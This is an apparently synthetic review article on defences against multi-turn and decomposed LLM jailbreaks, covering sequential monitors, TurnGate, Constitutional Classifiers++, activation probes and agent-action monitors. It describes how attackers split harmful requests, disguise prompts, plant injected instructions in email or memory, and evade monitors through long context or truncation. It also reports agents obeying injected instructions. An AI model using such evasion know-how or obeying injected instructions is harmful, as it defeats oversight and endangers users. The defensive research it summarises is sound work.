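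### Judging the messages as one task

A sequential monitor runs again after each user message. It judges the first message alone, then the first two together, then the first three, so that at message *i* it scores the list

*C*<sub>i</sub> = [*p*<sub>1</sub>, …, *p*<sub>i</sub>].

*Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (Chen, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) proposed this design for decomposed requests. In the version that Shen and colleagues later tested, the monitor is a general-purpose language model prompted to treat the user's messages as sub-tasks and estimate the probability that they are malicious when taken together. It does not read the system's replies, and it blocks the message if the probability is above 0.5.

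To test their monitors, Chen and colleagues built DecomposedHarm, a dataset of 4,634 tasks that includes agent jobs, image requests and ordinary questions, each with a version split into harmless-looking parts. Without a monitor, the split versions succeeded against GPT-4o 87% of the time on average. As a monitor, a small model with a carefully written prompt reached a defence success rate of 93%, ahead of Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, while cutting costs by 90% and delay by 50%. The researchers call such attacks "surprisingly easy" to defend against, and the monitor stayed robust when they mixed in many random tasks and used an automated red team.

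Pramod and colleagues tested monitors on agent tasks from DecomposedHarm. With false alarms limited to 10%, a model that read only the agent's current message missed more than a fifth of the harmful tasks. The same model missed 5.7% when it read the whole conversation up to that point. A model with only 2 billion parameters reached an AUC of at least 0.90 when it read the whole conversation, so a small monitor may well be good enough for tasks like these.

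### The turn that completes the harm

Shen and colleagues designed a monitor, TurnGate, to find the harm-enabling turn, which is the first turn where the reply would complete what a capable person needs to carry out a harmful aim. They chose this target because blocking the conversation after that reply would be too late to prevent the harm, and blocking it at the first question would turn away many honest people.

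Let *x*<sub>t</sub> be everything up to turn *t*, namely the earlier messages and replies, the latest message, and the reply that the system has drafted but not yet sent. Let Suff(*x*<sub>t</sub>, *g*) equal 1 if this information is enough to carry out *g*, and 0 otherwise. The harm-enabling turn is then

*t*\* = min{*t* : Suff(*x*<sub>t</sub>, *g*) = 1},

and *t*\* is infinite if the information is never enough.

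The harm-enabling turn depends on the chatbot's replies as well as the user's questions. Someone who asks three questions about a surprise party may have a complete plan at the third turn if the answers are detailed, but the same questions may never produce one if the answers are vague. A monitor that reads only the user's messages cannot distinguish these cases. TurnGate also reads the drafted reply, then passes or blocks it without knowing the user's aim.

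To train TurnGate, the researchers needed conversations with the harm-enabling turn marked. They took 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests in each of two subjects, chemistry and cybersecurity, and had an automated questioner pursue each request over several turns. After each reply, a judging model checked whether the questioner had enough information, and a harmful conversation ended as soon as the questioner did. Twenty conversations per request gave 8,000 harmful and 8,000 harmless dialogues. The harmless requests share technical vocabulary with the harmful ones, so that a monitor cannot tell them apart by alarming words alone.

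A second model then checked that each harmful dialogue was sufficient at the marked turn but not one turn earlier. The marks are still estimates because, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge, the point at which someone has enough depends on what they already knew, and another judge might choose a different turn.

### Training with penalties for bad timing

TurnGate is a version of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, that researchers trained in two stages. They first trained it on the correct decision at each turn, giving more weight to turns where a mistake would be more serious. They then used reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded decisions more likely and penalized ones less likely.

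| Decision | Before the harm-enabling turn | At the harm-enabling turn | In a harmless conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Reward | Penalty for a miss | Reward |
| Block | Penalty for blocking early | Reward | Penalty for a false block |

The penalty for blocking early can shrink as the harm-enabling turn approaches. In one version, blocking at turn 2 incurs half the full penalty if the harm-enabling turn is turn 4.

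The researchers compared TurnGate with other monitors on dialogues from requests they had kept out of the training data.

| Monitor | Harmless dialogues passed | Harmful dialogues missed | Blocked early | Blocked at the exact turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Sequential monitor, Qwen3-4B | 89.8% | 83.1% | 8.6% | 8.3% |
| Sequential monitor, GPT-OSS-120B | 70.2% | 46.8% | 25.8% | 27.4% |
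| Sequential monitor, GPT-5.2 | 64.8% | 41.2% | 29.6% | 29.2% |
| Monitor that also reads replies, GPT-5.2 | 82.6% | 78.7% | 7.3% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3-4B trained on whole-dialogue labels | 60.9% | 8.9% | 62.9% | 28.2% |
| TurnGate | 83.4% | 17.7% | 40.9% | 41.4% |

The sequential monitor based on GPT-5.2 blocked 59% of the harmful dialogues and 35% of the harmless ones, a difference of 24 percentage points. The difference was 66 points for TurnGate and about zero for Llama Guard 3, even though Llama Guard 3 also received the whole dialogue and the drafted reply.

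Reading more text did not help GPT-5.2 either. The version that also read the replies missed nearly twice as many harmful dialogues as the sequential monitor, and its two blocking rates differed by only 4 points. The first version's instructions were to judge whether the latest exchange produced harmful content, while the sequential monitor's were to judge what all the messages might achieve together. This difference in instructions probably explains much of the gap.

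Labels for individual turns also mattered. The model trained only on labels for whole dialogues missed few harmful dialogues, but it blocked 39% of the harmless ones and usually acted too soon.

TurnGate also tends to block too soon. The reinforcement learning stage cut its misses from 37.9% to 17.7%, but about two-thirds of that improvement came from additional early blocks rather than exact ones. But an early block still prevents the harm, and the share of harmless dialogues that TurnGate passed fell only from 84.0% to 83.4%.

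### Unfamiliar subjects and persistent attackers

TurnGate was trained on the same kind of dialogues used in the main test, while the sequential monitors were not. Shen and colleagues therefore also trained TurnGate on one subject and tested it on the other.

| Trained on | Tested on | Harmful dialogues missed | Harmless dialogues blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | Chemistry | 11.8% | 2.6% |
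| Cybersecurity | Chemistry | 41.2% | 26.1% |
| Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity | 20.8% | 7.1% |
| Chemistry | Cybersecurity | 50.3% | 13.7% |

On an unfamiliar subject, TurnGate missed two to four times as many harmful dialogues and blocked more harmless ones. On cybersecurity, its blocking rate was still 36 points higher for harmful dialogues than for harmless ones, compared with 23 points for the best untrained monitor. On chemistry, it did slightly worse than the best untrained monitor, with 33 points compared with 35. The single-subject versions blocked fewer harmless dialogues on their own subject than the combined version did overall, which suggests that an operator worried about one kind of harm might do better with a specialised monitor.

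The test dialogues come from only about 60 harmful and 60 harmless requests, so all these figures are less certain than the number of dialogues implies.

In a fixed set of dialogues, the attacker also cannot react to being blocked. In a separate test, the automated attacker worked against TurnGate directly. When TurnGate blocked a reply, the attacker could return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another route, much as a person can by editing an earlier message. It succeeded on 26% of the harmful requests with one round of five attempts, and on just under 68% with five rounds. Against the best of the other monitors, it succeeded about 77% of the time after five rounds.

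If each round had given the attacker an independent 26% chance of success, they would have succeeded within five rounds 78% of the time (1 − 0.74<sup>5</sup>). The actual rate was lower, so some requests must have been consistently harder to get past TurnGate. But a patient attacker still obtained most of what they wanted, at least when the operator did nothing about the repeated blocks.

### Why one study reports 93% and another far less

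Differences in scoring explain part of the gap between the two studies of sequential monitors. DecomposedHarm credits a monitor for any flag at or before the sub-task that makes the harmful goal achievable. The GPT-5.2 monitor would score 59% on the dialogues of Shen and colleagues under a similar rule that counts early blocks as successes. It scores 29% if only exact blocks count. The scoring rule can account for this drop from 59% to 29%, but not for the rest of the gap, from 93% to 59%.

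The harmful requests differ more. Many parts of a DecomposedHarm task are steps for an agent, such as sending a phishing email and then saving the passwords it collects. Few honest projects include both steps, so a monitor that sees them together has strong evidence of harmful intent. Shen and colleagues' dialogues consist of questions that a commercial model had already answered. A series of such questions about chemistry can have many innocent explanations.

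The harmless dialogues are also harder to recognise as harmless, because a monitor that grows suspicious as technical terms accumulate will block them too.

Finally, Chen and colleagues tuned their monitor's prompt for the task, while Shen and colleagues used the design as a comparison for their own system and kept the threshold at 0.5. More tuning might have improved the design's results, but it seems unlikely to have closed the whole gap, because even GPT-5.2 confused many honest conversations with harmful ones.

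The 93% figure is more relevant to a person who writes out a plan and sends it piece by piece, and the lower figures to an attacker who watches the replies and adapts. These figures can't be used to predict how many harmful conversations a monitor would catch in ordinary traffic, because nobody knows how common each kind of attacker is there.

### When more history makes a guard worse

Giving a guard model the earlier turns can reduce its accuracy. In *Conf-Guard*, Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026) ran the smallest version of Llama Guard 3 with and without the conversation history. Each time, they set the threshold so that the guard halted 5% of harmless conversations, then measured how often at least one harmful reply reached the user.

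| Attack conversations | Success when the guard reads the latest turn | Success when it also reads the history |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash attacking Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.6% | 60.6% |
| GPT-4.1 attacking GPT-5 | 22.1% | 42.8% |
| Attacks written by people | 40.7% | 37.2% |

Reading the whole conversation made the guard slightly better at detecting the human attacks but much worse at detecting the automated ones, possibly because many harmless turns make the harmful one harder to pick out, especially for a model with only a billion parameters. The guard did not need the history to find the harm in this test, because it eventually appeared in a reply.

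A detector makes better use of the turns if it is built to compare them. Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026) describe such a detector, from the security company Zscaler, in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*. It first summarises each message as a list of numbers. A small second network then processes these summaries in order, and can refer back to individual words where a summary is not enough.

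On 14,038 test conversations, this hierarchical detector caught 92.1% of the jailbreaks and flagged 2.8% of the safe conversations, for an F1 of 0.94. Claude Opus 4.7, which had no special training for the task, caught 78.3% and flagged 5.8%. When the researchers replaced the second network with a simple average of the summaries, the detector caught only 75.6% and flagged 4.6%. Both versions received the same messages, so the improvement came from modelling how the messages relate.

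The comparison with Claude favors the detector because it was trained on 98,626 conversations with many of the same attack strategies. Only about 4% of the attacks in its training data were decomposed requests. Roughly half relied on a disguise, such as a claimed profession or a fictional setting, and a disguise may leave more traces in the text than separate questions do. Jailbreaks also made up 42% of the test conversations. If one conversation in 10,000 were harmful, the same error rates would produce about 300 false alarms for every correct flag.

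### What it costs to reread

A prompt filter reads each message once, while a sequential monitor rereads the whole conversation every time a message arrives. For *n* messages of *ℓ* tokens each, the filter reads *nℓ* tokens and the monitor reads

*ℓn*(*n* + 1) / 2.

If messages are 200 tokens long, a filter that rereads the whole conversation at each new message processes 11,000 tokens over ten messages, compared with 2,000 if it reads each message once. Over a hundred messages, it processes about a million tokens instead of 20,000. A small, cheap model can make this affordable, but the cost still grows roughly with the square of the conversation's length.

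The hierarchical detector reduces computation by processing each message separately before comparing the summaries. A standard language model compares every token with every other token in its input. Reading 24 messages of 256 tokens together therefore takes about 38 million comparisons in each layer. Reading them separately takes about 1.6 million, and the second network, which compares the summaries, adds relatively few. The network that reads the separate messages has 278 million parameters, compared with 8 billion in the version of Llama Guard 3 that Shen and colleagues tested.

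*THRD*, a defence by Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), needs no training but much more computation at each turn. It prompts a language model to score the latest message from 1 to 5, to judge whether the conversation so far looks malicious, and in some cases to check whether the previous reply may have helped an attacker. It combines the results as

*F* = *R* + (1 − (*R* − 1)/4) · Ω,

where *R* is the score for the latest message and Ω is positive if the history or the previous reply looked unsafe. The history therefore counts most when the latest message looks innocent (*R* = 1) and not at all when the message is already alarming (*R* = 5). If the total has not fallen for three turns in a row, the system adds a further penalty. It answers normally up to a total of 2, answers with extra caution up to 3.5, and refuses above that.

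Ma and colleagues tested a defence that includes a check on the conversation history. On two small open models facing two automated multi-turn attacks, it reduced the attack success rate to between 0.2% and 4.0%. In one of these tests, the success rate was 86.7% with no defence, 1.6% with the full defence, and 26.1% with the history check removed. Only 18% of attacks on one model and 29% on the other led to a refusal at the first turn, so most took at least two turns to detect.

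For these attacks, the system relied mostly on what the user had asked for and only slightly on the order of the earlier turns. When the researchers shuffled those turns, attack success rose from 0.7% to 1.3% on one model and from 0.8% to 1.2% on the other.

To achieve these results, the system needed 15 to 22 extra seconds per turn on a single consumer graphics card, which is too slow for ordinary chat. After one refusal, it also refuses everything else in the conversation. This stops attackers from rephrasing, but it means that one false alarm blocks the rest of an honest user's conversation. If the system wrongly refused 1% of an honest user's messages, independently of one another, about 18% of honest conversations would be locked by the twentieth message. Ma and colleagues measured false refusals on single prompts, where the rate rose by about three percentage points, so the effect on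 long honest conversations remains unknown.

### Long conversations and changes of subject

Most systems limit the computation needed for long conversations by discarding part of them. The hierarchical detector keeps only the 24 most recent messages and at most 256 tokens of each, although some of its test conversations had 102 messages. An attacker could chat about something else until an early question is dropped, or place the important part of a message beyond the cut-off.

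Harmless messages can also obscure a harmful plan even when the monitor can still see all of it. Chen and colleagues found their monitors robust to this, but according to Pramod and colleagues, the same study showed that inserting random harmless tasks made the harmful goal harder to recognise. A monitor would have to identify which messages belong together, and a conversation covering three unrelated projects has many possible combinations.

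A monitor could instead look for a change of direction. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* measures "semantic drift", the distance between the user's first request and the current point in the conversation. But honest people often change the subject, and a move from birthday cakes to a tax return counts as a large drift. A harmful conversation may drift very little if it moves from household chemicals to more dangerous ones. A simple combination of drift, the build-up of sensitive details and the system's growing willingness to comply reached an AUC of only about 0.60.

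Conversation length can also mislead researchers about how well a monitor works. In CoSafe, a dataset that *Stateful Guardrails* examines, every harmful conversation has three user messages and every harmless one has a single message. A program that only counted messages would get a perfect AUC of 1. A monitor trained on such data could learn to flag longer conversations as harmful, whatever their content.

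The same paper compared guards on artificial conversations and on human-written attacks, with all conversations in the human set equal in length. The smallest Llama Guard 3 fell from an AUC of about 1 on the artificial conversations to 0.695 on the human set, while a small Qwen3Guard stayed at 0.997. Good results on artificial conversations therefore carry over for some guards but not others. Even the human test was fairly easy in one respect, because its harmless conversations were everyday chats rather than honest questions about dangerous subjects.

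### Honest people who explore the same subject

One harmless test dialogue from Shen and colleagues is about the sociology of drug trafficking. The user asks which social conditions sustain it, then how family networks support it across borders, then why enforcement has blind spots. Qwen3Guard blocked the first turn, a sequential monitor blocked the second, and a monitor that also read the replies blocked the third. Only TurnGate let the conversation finish. A student could have run into any of those blocks, though a smuggler might also ask the third question.

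To reduce such mistakes, *TRACE* makes the model write an innocent and a malicious explanation of the conversation and rate how plausible each is before it answers. Its training data included 600 harmless conversations about sensitive subjects. Across seven kinds of multi-turn attack, the average attack success rate fell from 74.9% to 14.5%, and the model still complied with 93.3% of the requests in tests for excessive refusal. Considering the innocent explanation explicitly seems to help, but a monitor that reads only the conversation cannot distinguish a toxicologist from a poisoner if both have the same conversation.

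*Conf-Guard* lets an operator choose what share of attacks to stop and then measure the effect on honest users. It adapts a statistical method called conformal prediction. The operator collects *n* attack conversations and marks the point at which each should have been halted. The system then picks the least strict threshold that halts at least (*n* + 1)*γ* of them in time, where *γ* is the share of attacks the operator wants to stop. With 60 conversations and a target of 90%, it must halt at least 55. A new attack drawn from the same source then has at least a 90% chance of being halted in time, whichever detector scores the conversations.

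A poor detector can meet this target only by halting many harmless conversations. When Zhang and colleagues limited false alarms to 5% of harmless conversations, their best version missed 4% of the attacks that GPT-4.1 made on GPT-5, 10% of those that one Gemini model made on another, and 20% of those written by people. To stop 90% of the human attacks with that version, an operator would have to halt more than 5% of harmless conversations. The guarantee also assumes that new attacks resemble the ones the operator collected. In tests on attack strategies missing from the collection, it held in most but not all cases.

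## How much is gained by judging the system's replies and actions?

A harmful request that gets past every check on the user's messages does no damage until the system replies or acts. A monitor at that point can judge what the system is producing instead of predicting it from the user's messages. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers screened both prompts and replies, but a separate classifier handled each, and attackers found ways past both.

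### Two classifiers with half the exchange each

A classifier that reads only the system's reply can miss content whose meaning depends on the prompt. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to plan a surprise party but to call it a dental appointment throughout. The reply tells twenty people to arrive at the dentist's by seven, which on its own looks like odd dental advice. The prompt explains the code, but the input classifier has to decide before there is a reply. The user can also scatter the request through a long document, so that it appears in one piece only when the model reassembles it.

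*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports both weaknesses in the earlier design. The harm was in the combination of prompt and reply, but neither classifier judged the two together.

Such disguises also make the model's answers worse. The researchers tested Claude Opus 4 on four-option science questions from GPQA, using two attacks that broke up the request and disguised the answer. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other. Since guessing gives 25%, the first attack left the model with about 15% of its advantage over guessing, and the second left it with about half. A novice who can't check the answers would gain little from the first attack. The second is more worrying, and the researchers expect that attackers could find disguises that do less damage to the answers.

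### Reading the reply in light of the prompt

The researchers replaced the two classifiers with one exchange classifier. It judges the prompt first, then rechecks the exchange after each batch of tokens in the reply. In the party example, its input would include both the instruction to use a code and the coded plan. They did not need to train a new model, because their existing input classifier also worked well when they gave it the reply.

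Paid outsiders then attacked both the old system and the new exchange classifier, using eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got more than five of the questions answered with at least half the detail an unguarded model gave. Testers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the old system and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier, so the rate fell by about half. Four of the 13 were universal jailbreaks, meaning they worked on all eight questions, and these took an average of 27 hours each to find. Testers found one universal jailbreak for the exchange classifier, which took 100 hours.

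These counts are small. If the two systems were equally robust and discoveries were independent, a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would occur about a quarter of the time. The systems also protected different versions of Claude, although the researchers doubt that this mattered much.

### A cheap first check

The exchange classifier needed 50% more computation than the pair it replaced. To reduce this, the researchers put a smaller classifier in front of it, in an arrangement called a cascade. The small classifier screens everything and passes anything suspicious to the larger one, which decides whether to refuse. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra computation but doesn't turn the user away, so the operator can set a low threshold there.

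If screening an exchange costs *c*<sub>1</sub> at the first stage and *c*<sub>2</sub> at the second, and the first stage escalates a share *e* of traffic, the average cost is

*c*<sub>1</sub> + *e* · *c*<sub>2</sub>.

The first-stage model used about a third as much computation as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. Average computation was therefore 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times what running the second stage on everything would have needed. Together with newer models and a more efficient pipeline, this reduced computation to less than a fifth of what the first exchange classifier needed.

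### Reading the model's internal activity

The final version has an even cheaper first stage. As Claude processes each token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

*p*<sub>t</sub> = σ(*w* · *h*<sub>t</sub> + *b*),

where *h*<sub>t</sub> is the list of activations at token *t*, *w* and *b* are learned, and σ turns the total into a probability of harm. Claude has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost nothing. The researchers estimate that a probe on a mid-sized open model takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

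Each training label covers a whole exchange, but the probe has to score every token. Suppose two exchanges open with the same question about cakes and only one turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% on the shared opening, even though it is harmless in both. The researchers gave more weight to the tokens that the probe already scored highest, so that it could score the opening low and react only when the harm appeared. They also averaged scores over 16 tokens to keep a single odd word from triggering a refusal.

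On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe nearly matched the larger of the two separate classifiers, though it flagged more harmless science questions. Averaging the probe's and the classifier's scores worked better than using either alone. The probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes, while two separate classifiers often made the same ones.

In the final system, the probe screens all traffic and escalates about 5.5% of it. The system then judges the escalated traffic by a weighted average of the probe's and the classifier's scores. The table compares the four systems.

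| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Test queries | Computation (old system = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system needs about a fortieth of the computation of the first exchange classifier. It also reduces computation from the two-stage cascade's 0.43 to 0.055, close to the eightfold reduction that the researchers report.

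The evidence on robustness is weaker. Testers found one vulnerability in the final system in 198,000 queries, but they would have found only one or two at the two-stage cascade's rate, so this result doesn't show that the final system is stronger. Pooling the three systems that judge the whole exchange gives a fairer comparison. Together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old design. If there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in 20. This is reasonable evidence that judging the exchange helps, though the researchers changed the rewards and half the questions partway through.

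No one found a universal jailbreak of the final system in more than 1,700 hours of testing. The paid testers found none for the two-stage cascade either, but *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports in a footnote that experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. Better-equipped attackers may therefore find a universal jailbreak even when a bounty programme doesn't.

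The 0.050% refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, during which the system ran without acting on its verdicts. The researchers compare it with the 0.38 percentage points that the first Constitutional Classifiers added to refusals. Their own version of the old design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so most of the improvement came before the exchange classifier.

The counts also don't separate out requests spread over several turns. An exchange classifier should do well when the model assembles the parts into one harmful reply, as in the tests by Jeon and colleagues. It has much less evidence of harm when the user collects separate harmless replies and combines them elsewhere.

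### How far probes can be trusted

In its announcement of the system, Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool than other classifiers because an attacker can manipulate a model's output much more easily than its internal activity. Google DeepMind's experience is less encouraging. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read the model's activations only while it processes the user's input, and the researchers left replies for later work. They compared the probes with Gemini models prompted to judge the same text.

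| Judge | Short attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Adaptive attacks missed | Harmless multi-turn security conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen probe | 8.6% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 13.5% | 20.7% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 20.9% | 33.9% | 13.1% |

The multi-turn attacks began innocently and became openly malicious. The probe missed three times as many of these as it did short attacks. In the adaptive attacks, another model had rewritten each request so that the harmful part fitted naturally into a story. The probe missed twice as many of those as Gemini 2.5 Flash did. Evidently, a probe with access to the model's activations can still fail to detect harm in an unfamiliar form.

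A probe that averaged its scores over the whole input missed 99% of attacks placed in very long prompts, because hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens diluted the few harmful ones. The chosen probe, which uses the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens, missed 3%. A designer who wants to cover long conversations has to make the same choice, since a harmful turn may be a small part of the conversation.

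The probes were still useful because they needed little compute. When the probe classified the clear cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash classified the uncertain 8%, the combination made fewer errors than either alone, although the margins of error overlap. Google has since deployed probes of this kind in Gemini.

### Instructions that never reach the filter

With an agent, the harmful instruction may not come from the user. Suppose a user asks for a summary of the day's email, and one email tells the agent to forward the whole mailbox to a stranger. A prompt filter correctly passes the user's request and never receives the attacker's instruction.

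*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools for such attacks. A month earlier, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) described how four research teams had broken AI agents within ten days. Their targets included Anthropic's agent for the Chrome browser and an agent's stored memory. An instruction planted in memory can take effect long after the agent first read it, in a conversation where every user message is innocent.

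An operator can also screen what the tools return. Anthropic does this in the "auto mode" of Claude Code, its programming agent, where a probe scans files, web pages and other tool results before the agent reads them. A second layer judges what the agent is about to do.

Screening tool results one at a time has the same weakness as screening prompts one at a time. An emailed request to book a meeting room may be legitimate if it comes from a colleague and an attack if it comes from a stranger.

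### Judging the conversation or judging the action

Pramod and colleagues argue that a monitor should focus on the agent's actions, because the agent has to act before either kind of attack can succeed. They tested this on about 6,200 traces, which are records of everything that a user, an agent and its tools sent one another. The decomposed requests came from Chen and colleagues' DecomposedHarm dataset. The 2,828 injection traces began as runs of AgentDojo, a public test of attacks on agents. The agent obeyed the hidden instruction in 1,881 of them. In the other 947, it ignored the instruction and finished the user's task.

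The main comparison used one model, Gemma 4, with two sets of instructions. A content-framed monitor judged whether the tasks in the conversation, taken together, looked malicious. An action-framed monitor read the same conversation but rated only the agent's latest action.

On decomposed requests, the content-framed and action-framed monitors performed almost equally, with AUCs of 0.960 and 0.952. On injections, the content-framed monitor scored 0.521, close to guessing, while the action-framed monitor scored 0.985. Another pair of monitors differed only in whether they read and judged the agent's own messages. Doing so raised the AUC on injections from 0.511 to 0.852 with Gemma 4 and from 0.617 to 0.987 with Qwen3.6.

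The content-framed monitor failed because every injection trace contained a hidden instruction, and the monitor reacted to it whether or not the agent followed it. Few tool results in ordinary traffic contain an attack, so the same monitor would probably separate harmful from harmless conversations much better there than it did in this test, where its AUC was 0.521. An operator might also want a warning about a malicious email that the agent had ignored. But the result shows that such a monitor can't distinguish attacks that worked from attacks that failed.

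The problem was milder in guard models. Llama Guard 4's AUC fell from 0.913 on decomposed requests to 0.803 on injections, and Qwen3Guard's fell from 0.897 to 0.634. Neither model has a category for an agent that follows instructions from the wrong person. When the researchers gave Llama Guard 4 their own list of policies, its result on injections didn't improve.

### The harm window

An AUC gives a monitor credit for a flag anywhere in the trace, even after the agent has sent the stolen data. Pramod and colleagues therefore mark a harm window for each harmful trace:

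*W* = [*E*, *O*<sub>exec</sub>].

The window runs from *E*, the first message in which the agent commits to anything harmful, to *O*<sub>exec</sub>, the tool call that completes the attacker's goal. The first flag counts only if it falls inside this window.

In the 72-message phishing example mentioned earlier, the agent drafts the email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. The window runs from message 25 to message 68. An interval fits agents better than the single harm-enabling turn that TurnGate looks for, because an agent can do several harmful things before it completes the last one. Across the benchmark, the median window is ten messages long for decomposed requests and two for injections.

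The next table gives the results with Gemma 4 when the monitor may flag at most 10% of harmless traces. In "extract and evaluate", the model first picks out suspicious quotations and then judges them without the rest of the trace.

| Monitor | Decomposed requests flagged at any point | Decomposed requests flagged in the window | Injections flagged in the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action, current message only | 78.4% | 33.4% | 62.4% |
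| Action, whole conversation | 94.3% | 43.3% | 94.9% |
| Extract and evaluate | 93.2% | 49.5% | 90.0% |
| Content, whole conversation | 95.6% | 16.6% | could not meet the 10% limit |

The action-framed monitors raised their first flag inside the window in only 33% to 50% of the decomposed requests. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the best threshold after seeing the results. With a threshold fixed in advance, the rate fell from 43% to 21% for the action-framed monitor that reads the whole conversation, and from 50% to 38% for extract and evaluate.

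Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early. Of the 21 that the researchers examined, 18 were on preparation, such as drafting the password-stealing email, which their rules place before the window. Two were on steps that were already harmful, so the label was probably late, and one was a plain mistake. Much of the content-framed monitor's low score also comes from flagging the user's request one message before the agent acted on it. Moving those flags to the agent's next message would raise its score from 17% to 41%.

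An operator who mainly wants to stop attacks could reasonably accept early flags. But early flags can also interrupt other people whose work begins the same way. For example, a monitor that stops the agent from drafting a fake password email would also stop a company's security team that wants one to train its staff.

### Requests that the model was about to refuse

To test whether monitors respond to what the agent does, Pramod and colleagues made "refusal twins", which copy a harmful trace up to a chosen point and then have the agent refuse to continue. In some twins, the refusal replaced the first harmful commitment, so the agent had done nothing the researchers count as harmful. Action-framed monitors still flagged 28% to 48% of these twins on most of the models tested, compared with the 10% of harmless traces they were allowed to flag.

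Content-framed monitors did worse. The one that read the whole conversation flagged 82% to 99% of the twins on nearly every model, and usually gave the refusal itself a suspicion score of 8 or 9 out of 10. A refusal typically names the harm being refused, and the monitor apparently treated this as confirmation of the user's intent.

Whether these flags are mistakes depends on how the operator uses them. The user in each twin had been sending the parts of a harmful request, so flagging the user was correct even though the agent was going to refuse. A flag that only blocks the next action achieves nothing here, but one that sends the account for human review may be useful.

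All these results come from synthetic data. A single Gemma model wrote the agents' messages and simulated the tools, and language models marked where the harm began in the decomposed requests. When two models marked the same 40 traces, they chose the same message in 67.5% of them. The main tests also did not include an attacker who adapted to the monitor.

### A probe that follows the agent

Judging every action with a second language model is slow and expensive, and a probe can avoid most of that delay and expense. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), Alfano, Stein and colleagues built a probe for Beam, a model from Reflection AI. The probe scores every token an agent reads or writes and carries a running summary forward, so each score can reflect earlier steps.

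The researchers trained the probe on about a million labelled pieces of agents' work, each covering one request, action or explanation, so that it could learn where in a session the harm occurred. In one example, a user tells an agent to carry on with a routine "offboarding" job. In the first message, the user asks the agent to list what is on the system, and the probe's score stays below its threshold. In the next, the user asks it to overwrite billing records so nobody can recover them, and the probe flags both the request and the agent's attempt to carry it out. Kimi K3, a large language model used as a text monitor, flags neither.

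At a threshold meant to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of the harmful pieces and Kimi K3 caught 72.7%. The probe had an advantage because it was trained on labels produced in the same way as the test labels, while Kimi K3 had only written instructions. The test also excluded pieces that the automated judge could not label with confidence, which probably made it easier for both. On isolated requests, the text monitors were better than the probe at catching harm with few false alarms. The probe was better at recognising harmful requests than harmful help from the agent, which is a drawback when each request looks innocent.

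False alarms were much rarer in ordinary work than in the cybersecurity sessions used to set the threshold. The probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions. Running the probe on an extra graphics processor slowed Beam's output by only 0.6% when 64 people were using the model at once.

Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that an automated red team had already made on Beam. Originally, 8.27% of the attempts succeeded. The probe would have flagged most of these by the end of the reply, leaving 0.56%, a fifteenfold reduction. The reduction is smaller for a persistent attacker, who needs to succeed only once per goal. The red team had achieved 77 of its 88 harmful goals at least once, and it would still have achieved 16 of them with the probe running. The red team had no feedback from the probe, so attackers who could adapt to it would probably do better.

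### Work divided between agents

A monitor that judges actions still needs enough of the record to interpret them. In the DecompBench experiments, each conversation contained a single ordinary step, so such a monitor would have flagged little.

A harmful task can also be split up within a single product. Pramod and colleagues point out that one agent may divide a task among several others, so that no single assistant's trace contains the harmful goal. A monitor that reads each assistant's trace separately then has the same weakness as a filter that reads one message at a time. They suggest monitoring the agent that divides the task, because its record contains every part. When a person divides the work between separate conversations, there is no such agent to monitor.

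## What can be seen only across conversations and accounts?

Investigators at AI companies compare sessions and accounts to find harmful tasks that people have split into parts. The cases these investigators publish are the best available record of how people do this in practice.

### Recorded cases

The job fraud that OpenAI described in 2025 continued after the hiring. People who had apparently got jobs asked ChatGPT to write code, fix faults and draft messages to colleagues, as many employees do. They also asked for cover stories to explain why they avoided video calls or worked odd hours. These requests could be linked across accounts to invented applicants and referees, and to texts recruiting real people to keep a company laptop at home or lend their identity for a background check.

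The behaviour matched schemes that Microsoft and Google had described publicly, and OpenAI banned dozens of accounts. In the later wave, OpenAI could tell two groups apart by their requests. Core operators automated CVs and looked for recruits, while apparent contractors filled in applications and asked about their pay. OpenAI did not say how long either wave ran before it noticed, and it believed it could see only a small part of the activity in the first wave.

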